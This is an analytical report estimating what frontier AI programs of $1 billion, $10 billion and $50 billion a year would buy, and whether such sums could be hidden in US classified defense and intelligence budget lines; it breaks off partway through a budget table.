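# Frontier AI spending compared with US classified budgets

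## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The United States pays for some of its military and intelligence work through classified budgets. Congress approves the money and the Treasury pays it out as usual, but the published budget shows only the amount, not what it buys. Spy satellites and stealth aircraft were first funded this way. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now cost so much to build that people compare the effort with the large government projects of the last century, especially the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb.

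The question is whether the government could pay for an AI program costing billions or tens of billions of dollars a year within its existing classified budget lines, without anyone noticing. If the answer is yes for some size of program, that shows only that the money could be found, and is not evidence that anyone has spent it.

### Whose notice?

The government routinely keeps details of intelligence and military spending from the public. By law the President must disclose the total sum requested for the National Intelligence Program, the larger of the two parts of the intelligence budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the Director of National Intelligence need not disclose anything else about that program's budget, including which agencies would get the money. It is normal for the public not to have heard of a new multibillion-dollar satellite.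 Congress funded the F-117 stealth fighter, which flew for seven years before the Pentagon acknowledged it in 1988.

Secrecy from Congress is the hard case. The Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out money without an appropriation, which is a law that Congress passes. The officials who run the National Intelligence Program also have to justify each of its parts to the House and Senate intelligence committees in classified budget books. Somebody on Capitol Hill therefore ordinarily knows what the public does not, and a claim that a program could go unnoticed means little until one says who fails to notice. Four levels matter:

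- **A few leaders:** for instance the chair and the senior minority member of a committee, who may hear of a program in person and without their staff.
- **The committees:** the members of the armed services, appropriations and intelligence committees who handle the program, with the cleared staff who read its budget papers.
- **All of Congress:** the 535 voting members, most of whom sit on none of those committees.
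- **The public:** journalists, researchers and foreign governments included.

"Notice" means learning that the program exists. An analyst who spots an unexplained $3 billion rise in a classified budget line has a clue that may lead nowhere.

### How federal money works

The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. The President first sends Congress a budget request, and Congress then passes appropriations, which set the enacted sum. Comparing a request with an enacted sum can create the appearance of a trend that does not exist. The Congressional Research Service puts the intelligence budget at $106.3 billion enacted for fiscal 2024. The requests were $101.6 billion for 2025 (adding its two parts) and $115.5 billion for 2026. The budget therefore appears to shrink by almost $5 billion between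 the 2024 enacted sum and the 2025 request, and to grow by almost $14 billion between the 2025 and 2026 requests.

Congress grants budget authority, which is legal permission to commit federal money. Officials use up the authority when they sign a contract, and the cash leaves the Treasury later, as the contractor delivers. If Congress grants $10 billion for computers that will arrive over three years, the budget shows $10 billion of authority in the first year, though the Treasury may pay out only $2 billion by the end of that year. Actual spending, called outlays in budget papers, can lag authority by years, so a fair comparison compares authority with authority.

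Defense money also comes in kinds, each with a purpose and a time limit for new commitments:

| Kind of money | What it pays for | Usual time limit | What it might buy in an AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Finished equipment | Three years | Chips and servers |
| Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) | Designing and trying out new systems | Two years | Researchers, experiments, prototype computing |
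| Operation and maintenance | Running costs, repairs, most civilian pay | One year | Rented cloud computing, electricity |
| Military construction | Buildings and sites | Five years | Data center buildings |

The last column is a rough guide, because the same computing could fall under different headings depending on whether the government bought, developed or rented it. Procurement and RDT&E together make up the acquisition budget, which contains most of the Pentagon's visible classified money.

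Most defense spending is discretionary, which means Congress has to vote on it, normally each year. Mandatory spending, such as Social Security, continues under existing law without an annual vote. The Pentagon also uses "mandatory" for money it seeks through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority. After Congress appropriates money, a department can move some of it to a purpose other than the one Congress saw when it voted, which is called reprogramming. Large moves need approval from congressional committees.

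### What "classified" covers in a budget

A classified line is an entry in the public budget that gives an amount but not what the money is for, usually under the label "Classified Programs". Anyone can add these lines up and follow them from year to year. The Air Force's share needs particular care because part of it is pass-through, money that appears in its budget but goes to other agencies.

A special access program (SAP) is a classified program with stricter access rules than its secrecy level alone would require. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs an official to admit them by name. Knowing that a program is an SAP doesn't tell you where its funding appears in the budget. The B-21 bomber has public budget lines even though special access rules protect much of its detail, while a single classified line may fund many programs.

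The intelligence budget has two parts. The National Intelligence Program (NIP) pays for work that serves more than one department, such as satellite imagery, and for all of the Central Intelligence Agency. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) pays for intelligence for the military's own needs, mainly to support operations. The government publishes only the total for each program, and the fiscal 2026 request was $81.9 billion for the NIP and $33.6 billion for the MIP. The Congressional Research Service notes that some programs have received money from both.

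Adding these totals to the Pentagon's classified lines would count some dollars twice, because the National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies belong to the Defense Department, and much of their money is already in its budget.

### The program, and three sizes for it

A frontier AI program is an effort to train and run AI models as capable as the best that exist. It needs at least tens of thousands of specialized chips, connected so that they can work on one problem, and a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. It also needs data, researchers and engineers whom private companies want to hire too, and a great deal of computing for experiments that never become a finished model. A government program would add guards, vetted staff and protected networks. The training run, the computation that produces one model, costs far less than the whole program, so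 claims that a rival could be built for the price of a single run underestimate the cost.

Companies and governments also record spending differently. Capital spending is money paid up front for long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Amortized cost is the share of an asset's price charged to the period in which it is used. A company that buys $12 billion of chips and expects them to last four years can report a cost of $3 billion a year. A federal agency buying the same chips would generally need all $12 billion in budget authority at the start, so its first-year figure would be four times the company's.

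The comparison uses three test sums: $1 billion, $10 billion and $50 billion a year. They are not forecasts of what a secret program would cost. AI prices change quickly and depend on what one counts, and the classified total is itself partly an estimate. If each check used the newest cost figure, a reader could not tell whether two checks disagreed because of the rules or the figures. The report therefore checks the same fixed sums against the budget totals, the rules for moving money, the committees and the electricity supply. A reader with a different estimate can place it between two of the sums. In comparisons with federal money, each sum counts as new budget authority for one year.

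### Who has proposed a government project

The best-known proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members voted for, is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defines AGI as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains.

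Under the first of two measures, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Under the second, the Secretary of Defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority rating for defense orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

The recommendation does not specify a sum or mention secrecy. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong reported for Reuters that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. Commission member Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) in February that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He cited both the Apollo program and the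 Manhattan Project as models of contracting with industry.

Apollo was a public program with a public budget, while the makers of the atomic bomb hid the project's purpose from most of the Congress that paid for it. Kuiken's point holds for both, which suggests that the commission chose the name to convey scale and urgency. The recommendation does not include wartime secrecy, and a program that begins with Congress establishing and funding it can hardly be secret from Congress. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commission's next report again called for Congress to start an initiative, this time mainly for quantum technology, with AI included.

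*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) set out a fuller design. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of Gladstone AI, spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and data center executives. They credit Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with bringing the idea into wide discussion through a June 2024 essay, in which he argued that proposals as drastic as nationalizing the research would one day reach the President's desk.

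The Harrises doubt that the government could pay for everything. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI, which the Harrises put at almost 20% of federal discretionary spending. They expect a national project to cost significantly more than that each year once security, control of the AI systems and governance are added. Their estimate is over six times the largest test sum and looks high for a single program, since the $300 billion covers several competing companies and the services they sell to customers.

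They propose that private investors keep funding the growth in capabilities and receive returns from some of the project's outputs, perhaps with favorable tax treatment. The government would pay directly for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to support. They want the government's share to be "no-year" money, which stays available until it is spent, so that yearly budget delays in Congress could not freeze the work. They concede that such money is hard to get because Congress gives up some of its power by granting it. They add that any major government funding would need Congress's buy-in.

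Their view of secrecy is more mixed. The technology would need far more protection than AI companies now provide, and the project would work closely with intelligence agencies and run offensive operations against rivals, so some of its money would almost certainly be classified. They also worry that local records and freedom of information requests could expose sensitive details of a site.

The Harris and Harris interviewees all agreed that the project would use too much energy for its existence to be concealed from adversaries. These experts are unnamed, and their judgment concerns a facility of roughly a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, so it is weak evidence about a program at the $1 billion level. The Harrises also want the project to answer to elected representatives, and argue that visible democratic oversight would help the United States win allies.

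They would probably place it under the Department of Energy, which would supervise while the AI companies did the work. Searching only Pentagon budget lines for a hidden program would therefore miss money that went through another department.

Neither proposal involves hiding a program from legislators. The claim that a frontier AI program could be hidden in existing classified budget lines goes well beyond what the best-known advocates of a government project have asked for, so it needs its own evidence.

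### Two changes of name

Some sources call the Department of Defense the Department of War, a secondary title it has used since an executive order of 5 September 2025. Both names refer to the same department and the same budget.

Under the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order of 29 September 2026, federal agencies must also write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies do not have to revise older regulations, contracts or grants. Statutes keep the old wording unless Congress amends them. A search of budget documents therefore needs both terms.

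The new usage also conflicts with an older one. The Harrises, like most writers on AI, use "superintelligence" only for systems significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. In a federal document written after September 2026, "super intelligence" may refer to software that simply sorts invoices.

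## Pricing a frontier AI program

In 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent about $500 million on the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. Computing for all its research that year cost about $5 billion, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified to a computing bill of $50 billion for 2026. People quote each of these sums as the price of frontier AI. Two years of growth explain part of the hundredfold gap between the smallest and the largest. The rest arises because the first figure covers only final training runs, the second covers all research computing, and the third is the company's computing bill.

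Denain and Wu write for Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development with public data. The leading companies publish little about their costs, so outsiders depend heavily on Epoch's estimates, which are careful but unaudited.

### The training run

Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which analysts count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Graphics processing units (GPUs) perform this arithmetic. Analysts commonly use the H100, a data center GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, as the standard for comparison, and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" by their peak speed.

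Denain and Wu price a run with this formula:

*Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × 3,600) × price of one chip for one hour*

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The part in brackets is the work one chip does in an hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by it gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying that by the hourly rental price per chip gives the cost in dollars.

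Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 peaks at 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 30% utilization it completes about 1.07×10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At that rate, the run would take about 470 million chip-hours, or 195,000 H100s working for 100 days. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual rental deals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October 2026. At that price, the run would cost about $1.3 billion.

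Denain and Wu allow for utilization between 15% and 35% and prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges alone, the cost of Grok 4 varies from $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion. They also assume much lower utilization for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves through scored attempts at tasks. A model that relies heavily on that stage therefore costs more than one with the same FLOP count that relies on it less.

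A developer that owns its chips can use the amortized cost instead. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume a price that works out at about $45,000 per H100. Spread over four years, that is $1.28 an hour, and electricity adds about 12 cents. The same run then costs roughly $660 million, half the rental figure. The rental price also covers the building, the staff who maintain the machines and the owner's profit.

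Epoch AI priced 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, by adding hardware depreciation and energy, which is called the amortized method. It found that the cost of a training run grew 2.4 times a year. Dror Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates for the most expensive run to date. The latest, from July 2026, is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year, they would have risen eighteenfold over that period. Either growth has slowed or the most expensive recent models are missing from the data, and Poleg warns that the estimates cover only some models.

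Public data on frontier training runs may well be incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Extending that rate from Grok 4 puts a frontier run in mid-2026 at 2×10²⁷ to 3×10²⁷ FLOP. But Epoch AI says it has had limited data since early 2025 on closed frontier models, whose developers keep the details private. For the closed models of 2026, outsiders can only guess at training compute from the number of chips a company probably had. Such guesses come to about 10²⁷ FLOP for two leading models from the first half of the year, somewhat below the extrapolated range.

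### Research computing and staff

A developer spends most of its research computing on smaller-scale experiments, artificial training data, ideas that fail, and models it never releases, rather than on the final training runs of the models it does release. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6% of research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai, and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

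Those shares allow a rough estimate of the cost of a research effort from the price of a run. If a run on the scale of Grok 4 costs $1.3 billion to rent and is the year's only release, the research computing around it comes to about $6 billion at MiniMax's share and $13 billion at OpenAI's. The multiplier is rough because it is based on only three companies, and because the published shares measure dollars, while experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

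Staff costs come next. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and of the two Chinese companies. The Anthropic figures are the least certain because they rely on press reports of the company's projections.

| Spending, $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
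| Running models, mostly for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Excluding the cost of running models, research computing accounts for 51% to 60% of spending at all three companies, despite a thirtyfold difference in their total spending. As a rule of thumb, a program without customers would spend about 60% of its budget on computing. A government program would save on marketing but spend more on guards and vetting. It could not offer company shares, which AI companies use to reward many of the researchers it would want to hire, so more of its pay would have to be in cash.

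### Chips, buildings and power

Companies now measure large data centers by the electricity their computers can draw. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. These figures come from a model of a US site that is owned by a large cloud company, runs on grid power and uses Nvidia's GB200 systems, the generation after the H100.

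Epoch AI puts the yearly cost at $8.5 billion per gigawatt, with the capital cost spread over the life of the equipment. That rises to about $13 billion if the chips last only three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. A program that had to stay at the frontier would replace its chips early and pay closer to $13 billion.

Other estimates of the up-front cost range from about $32 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The research firm Bernstein estimated about $35 billion and Nvidia $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein suspected that Nvidia had future, more expensive chips in mind. For Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost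 $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* cites an estimate from the manufacturer Foxconn of up to $47 billion, plus $1.3 billion a year for electricity. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI lists, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. It runs on Amazon's own chips.

$38 billion is a reasonable middle figure, with a range of perhaps $32 billion to $60 billion. These estimates are all for commercial sites, and a building fit for highly classified work would cost more.

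A gigawatt of new equipment holds roughly one million H100-equivalents. At Bernstein's price of $5.9 million per fully installed rack, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks. Each rack contains 72 GPUs with about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, which makes the total slightly more than one million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's computers, which include some older chips, work out to about 0.9 million per gigawatt at the end of 2025. Using the round figure of one million, the full cost of owning one H100-equivalent, including its share of the building, is about $38,000.

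### Running the model, and why company totals mislead

The largest numbers in the news come from the capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in January the four planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and that by July they planned to spend $720 billion to $745 billion. By the end of October the range was $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because of late deliveries of outside capacity, and Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same total. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier.

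Like the $300 billion for 2025 that the Harrises cited, this total covers several rivals and their customers, so it is much more than one frontier program costs. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which rents machines to customers, and Meta uses many of its GPUs to choose which posts and ads people see. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta) together had access to less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

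The developers' bills are a better measure of what a frontier AI program costs. OpenAI spent a reported $16 billion on computing in 2025, a third of the 2026 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

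These bills include the computing used to serve customers, which took about 40% of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025. If the same share applied to both companies now, Anthropic's current rate would include about $24 billion a year for research and training, and OpenAI's $50 billion would include about $30 billion. The actual research figures may well be lower, because both companies' sales have grown sharply in 2026 and serving more customers takes more computing.

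A secret program would have no paying customers, so it could leave out almost all of this layer, but it would still have to run the finished model for its own users. Z.ai, which had little revenue in early 2025, spent only 3% of its total on running models, and a program serving a few hundred analysts might manage on a similar share. A program that used a model to read intercepted communications around the clock could need far more, perhaps as much as it spent on training. The amount would depend on how the program's managers chose to use the model, which can't be determined from company accounts.

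### What the test sums buy

The table below shows what $1 billion, $10 billion and $50 billion a year would buy, with 60% of each sum going to computing. The "owned" rows assume that the government buys the chips and the building and pays the first year's running costs, at $38.9 billion per gigawatt. The "rented" rows assume H100s rented all year at $2.74 an hour, or $24,000 per chip a year. The last column shows the largest run that the whole fleet could complete in 100 days at 30% utilization. That run would take 27% of the year's computing, a larger share than any of Denain and Wu's three companies devoted to final runs.

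| Yearly sum | How obtained | H100-equivalents | Computer power | Largest 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Owned | 15,000 | 15 megawatts | 4×10²⁵ |
| $1 billion | Rented | 25,000 | 32 megawatts | 6×10²⁵ |
| $10 billion | Owned | 150,000 | 150 megawatts | 4×10²⁶ |
| $10 billion | Rented | 250,000 | 320 megawatts | 6×10²⁶ |
| $50 billion | Owned | 770,000 | 770 megawatts | 2×10²⁷ |
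| $50 billion | Rented | 1.25 million | 1.6 gigawatts | 3×10²⁷ |

At $1 billion a year, the program could train a model with two or three times the compute of GPT-4, which took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP. Such a model would use about a tenth of the compute xAI used for Grok 4. The program could not compete with the leading companies at this level of spending, but it would support a respectable research group and many specialized models.

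A $10 billion program could roughly match the training run for Grok 4, the largest on record, which dates from July 2025. If training compute has kept growing at the usual rate since then, the program would start about a year behind. Its $6 billion computing budget would be about a quarter of what Anthropic seems to spend on research and training at its current rate.

Only the $50 billion program reaches the frontier. Its largest run would fall within the extrapolated range for mid-2026, and its computing budget would equal the rough estimate for OpenAI's research and training. The 60% rule probably understates that budget, since it leaves $20 billion for staff and other costs, and no AI company spends nearly that much on staff. If $5 billion covered those costs, the fleet would be 50% larger. The $50 billion total is close to the $46 billion that the Pentagon has openly requested for AI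 infrastructure.

A program that spent $50 billion every year would stay at the frontier for roughly a year. Suppose it keeps its old machines and gets 30% more computing per dollar each year, the rate Berg and Ho assume. Its fleet would be 2.3 times its original size in the second year and four times in the third. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, it would require 5 and then 25 times the original compute in those years. The program would therefore fall to less than half the frontier after one year and to about a sixth after two. Finding $50 billion once in classified budget lines would not be enough to keep it at the frontier.

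That assumes the companies can keep up their pace, which Epoch AI doubts they can do for long. Spending on AI chips and data centers will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US economic output. The leading developers have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once that share can't rise much further, fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year. If frontier compute grew only 2.3-fold next year, the program would keep its place.

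Delay is a disadvantage of owning rather than renting. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus data center in just over four months, when sixteen months would normally be very impressive. If a government program took sixteen months from the first contract to the first run, the frontier would advance about eightfold in the meantime, assuming the fivefold trend held. Renting avoids the wait, but only if someone has a million chips available.

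That is doubtful at present. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on its November earnings call that the computing Nvidia supplies to cloud companies was fully in use, according to *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Prices reflect the scarcity. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200 so far in 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median advertised price for the newest GPUs rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Estimates vary widely. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for the B200 alone. A B200 does the work of about two and a half H100s, so that price comes to $3.80 per H100-equivalent, about 40% above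 the price in the table.

The pattern is similar for large contracts. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. Even if the second site doubled that capacity, the price per unit of compute would be higher than in the table, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

Renting buys more computing in the first year and less after that. At these prices, twenty months' rent on a chip would cover the cost of owning it, including the building. After that, an owner pays only to run the chip, while a tenant keeps paying full rent. Renting also spreads the budget authority over many years and makes the program harder to trace, because the chips sit in a private company's building and on its books.

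### A project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo

The test sums are well below peak spending on the historical projects that people compare AI with. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US economic output, which Berg and Ho put at about $122 billion a year today. Apollo-era spending on NASA peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. The $50 billion test sum is about two-fifths of the Manhattan Project figure.

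Berg and Ho estimated what the Apollo share could buy over three years. They took $244 billion a year, set aside 20% for costs other than hardware, and converted the rest into chips at 2025 prices, with performance per dollar improving 30% each year. Running all the chips for 100 days at 40% utilization gives a training run of about 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP, more than 5,000 times GPT-4's. Half the money would give about 6×10²⁸ FLOP. They also projected Nvidia's sales to US companies and supposed that one project absorbed most of the chips, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents and a run of 3×10²⁹ FLOP.

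Chip prices have fallen since July 2025. Berg and Ho's assumptions imply a full cost of about $56,000 per H100-equivalent, against about $38,000 now, so a project that began today would initially get about 50% more computing per dollar. Over three years, the Apollo share would buy 26 million H100-equivalents and a training run of about 1.8×10²⁹ FLOP. The Manhattan share would buy half as many chips and a run half as large. Berg and Ho assume higher utilization than the test calculations do, and a less precise number format in which the chips work twice as fast. Under the stricter conditions of the test calculations, the two runs shrink to about 7×10²⁸ and 3×10²⁸ FLOP.

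The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts for 27 million chips looks too low because it assumes each chip draws only 40% of its full power on average. Epoch AI's 2026 data center model uses 71%, which would raise the figure to about 13 gigawatts. Either figure is several times the power of any AI data center now running, and classifying the budget could not hide a load that large.

Berg and Ho set aside several difficulties, including the effect of so much new demand on prices. The rent increases of 2026 suggest how large that effect could be. Berg and Ho also point out that a national project would do more than add new spending. Gathering existing private chips under one organization would by itself give the largest project four or five times as much compute.

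The US government would have to spend $244 billion on AI in 2026 to match the Apollo share. The four large technology companies now plan to spend about three times that amount in a single year, with Amazon and Google together accounting for at least $415 billion.

### The price of being a year behind

The best objection to all these figures is that a secret program may not need to be at the frontier. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it quickly gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, a range too wide for the average to be useful. Kress said in November that the price of AI output had fallen nearly 60% since May, even as chips became more expensive to rent.

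Those figures are for running a model. Training also gets cheaper, for other reasons. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, last year's frontier training run needs a fifth of the compute of this year's. By that measure, $10 billion a year buys a program about one year behind the frontier, and $1 billion buys one two to three years behind. The gap in capability may be smaller, because a follower can use methods that the leaders had to discover.

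Denain and Wu write that some of the discoveries spread through publications or rumor. A follower can also study how a rival's model behaves, or train its own model on the rival's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for that purpose. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, a small fraction of the lowest test sum. Epoch AI judges that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not too far behind the leaders in quality. An agency that wanted a capable model on a classified network could start with one of those for free.

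A follower can get only so far by borrowing ideas. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs, since they could skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu draw no conclusion from three companies. Elsewhere, Epoch AI argues that borrowed ideas probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in computing. Even a follower that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need about three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. A government program might do better than a Chinese start-up if American companies told it what they knew.

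The objection holds for a program that only wants useful AI in a secure building. Such a program might cost well under $1 billion a year, which could easily be hidden in a classified budget line. The objection fails for a program meant to give its owner capabilities that rivals lack. A model a year behind the public frontier provides no lead, even if it was trained on secret data, because a foreign intelligence service could rent a better one. Staying ahead of the companies takes the full $50 billion every year, and that figure will probably rise. The leading developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, much of which their profits can't cover.

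## Estimating the classified budget

Each year, alongside the President's budget, the Pentagon's finance office publishes exhibits, which are long lists of research projects and purchases. The rows have to add up to the sums requested from Congress, so the office includes secret programs as lump sums without describing them.

Those sums are easy to add up, but they overlap with the two intelligence totals, and no public document gives the size of the overlap.

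### Research money

The first document to read is the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), released in April 2026 with the fiscal 2027 request. An ordinary row has a line number, a project code, a title, a stage of development and three years of funding. The row for the Air Force's new F-47 fighter shows $5.0 billion for 2027. Rows for classified work are numbered 999, have a code consisting entirely of nines, and are titled "Classified Programs". Even these rows are marked "U" for unclassified, because the sums are public.

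The total for all such rows appears in a summary on the third page. The split by service comes from the pages that follow.

| Classified research rows, $ billion | 2025 actual | 2026 total | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Air Force | 18.3 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Space Force | 5.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| Defense agencies | 8.8 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
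| Total | 35.3 | 37.2 | 58.7 |

The 2027 request is $21.5 billion (58%) above the 2026 total. The Air Force and Space Force account for 95% of the increase.

The 2025 figures are what the Defense Department recorded after the year ended. The 2026 figures combine the ordinary appropriation with money from the reconciliation law of July 2025, which gave the department $156.2 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The 2027 figures are a request, and Congress had passed neither the authorization nor the appropriation when the Congressional Research Service last reviewed the 2027 defense bills.

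The department planned to put $5.5 billion of the reconciliation money into classified research, including $4.1 billion for the Space Force. The Space Force's ordinary 2026 appropriation for classified research was $2.4 billion, less than half of what it had in 2025. Without the reconciliation money, classified research appears to fall to $31.6 billion in 2026, and the $58.7 billion requested for 2027 appears to be an increase of more than 85%. None of the 2027 request is reconciliation money.

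The exhibits use "total obligational authority", a Pentagon measure that differs from budget authority only by small adjustments, so the figures are close enough to compare with the test sums.

The R-1 lists the defense agencies' whole $9.0 billion under one entry, "Classified Organization". It breaks defense-wide research down by organization, and the Missile Defense Agency and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency each have an entry. The National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, have none, so their research money is probably in the classified entry.

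### What the stage of development reveals

The Pentagon divides its research money into stages, from basic research through prototypes to "operational system development", which officially means improving systems already in the field or approved for production. About 99% of the classified research money for 2027 is in this last stage, including all of the Navy's, Air Force's and Space Force's.

Classified programs make up two-thirds of the discretionary money requested for this stage. It is hard to believe that nearly all secret research consists of upgrades, so the services almost certainly use the stage for classified work of every kind. A new AI laboratory and a better radar for an old aircraft would fall in the same row.

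The Army is the exception. Its $512 million is the smallest amount, but its rows give the most detail because they spread the money over five stages. Slightly more than half is for prototypes.

Gaps in the line numbers may indicate roughly how many classified projects share a lump sum. In the defense-wide list, the numbers jump from 283 to 293 in the middle of the entries for intelligence, communications and cyber work. The missing numbers may have belonged to classified projects before the finance office folded those projects into row 999. Gaps can also appear when ordinary projects end, so counting them is a weak method, but there are few others.

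### Purchases

The same method works for equipment. The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) gives total procurement of $186.5 billion for 2025, $223.8 billion for 2026 and $413.1 billion requested for 2027. According to its footnotes, the separate Budget Appendix places $5.8 billion of the 2027 request under the wrong account, but this error doesn't change the total.

The Air Force has long made most of the Pentagon's secret purchases, and published figures allow a quick estimate of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* lists the classified budgets of the Air Force and Space Force for three years. Its Space Force figures match the research rows in the R-1 to the thousand dollars. Its Air Force figures are much larger than the research rows, at $57.0 billion compared with $29.1 billion for 2027. The $27.9 billion difference is most likely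 the Air Force's classified procurement.

This is an inference, and the difference might include some operations money. But in that case the Space Force figure would probably exceed its research rows as well, and it does not. The sizes of the Air Force's accounts are also consistent with the inference. In 2025 the difference was $26.7 billion, and only one Air Force procurement account, "Other Procurement" at $31.0 billion, was big enough to hold that much. The account nominally covers items such as vehicles, radios and base equipment. If all the secret purchases were in it, they made up 86% of the account.

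The magazine's article gives the combined rise in the two services' classified budgets as nearly $9 billion, but its table shows a rise of $19.8 billion, from $54.6 billion in 2026 to $74.3 billion in the 2027 request. The article seems to have counted only the Air Force's $9.0 billion increase and left out the Space Force's $10.8 billion. The table is the better source because the R-1 independently confirms its Space Force figures.

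Adding the inferred purchases to the research rows gives the classified part of the acquisition budget:

| $ billion | 2025 actual | 2026 total | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
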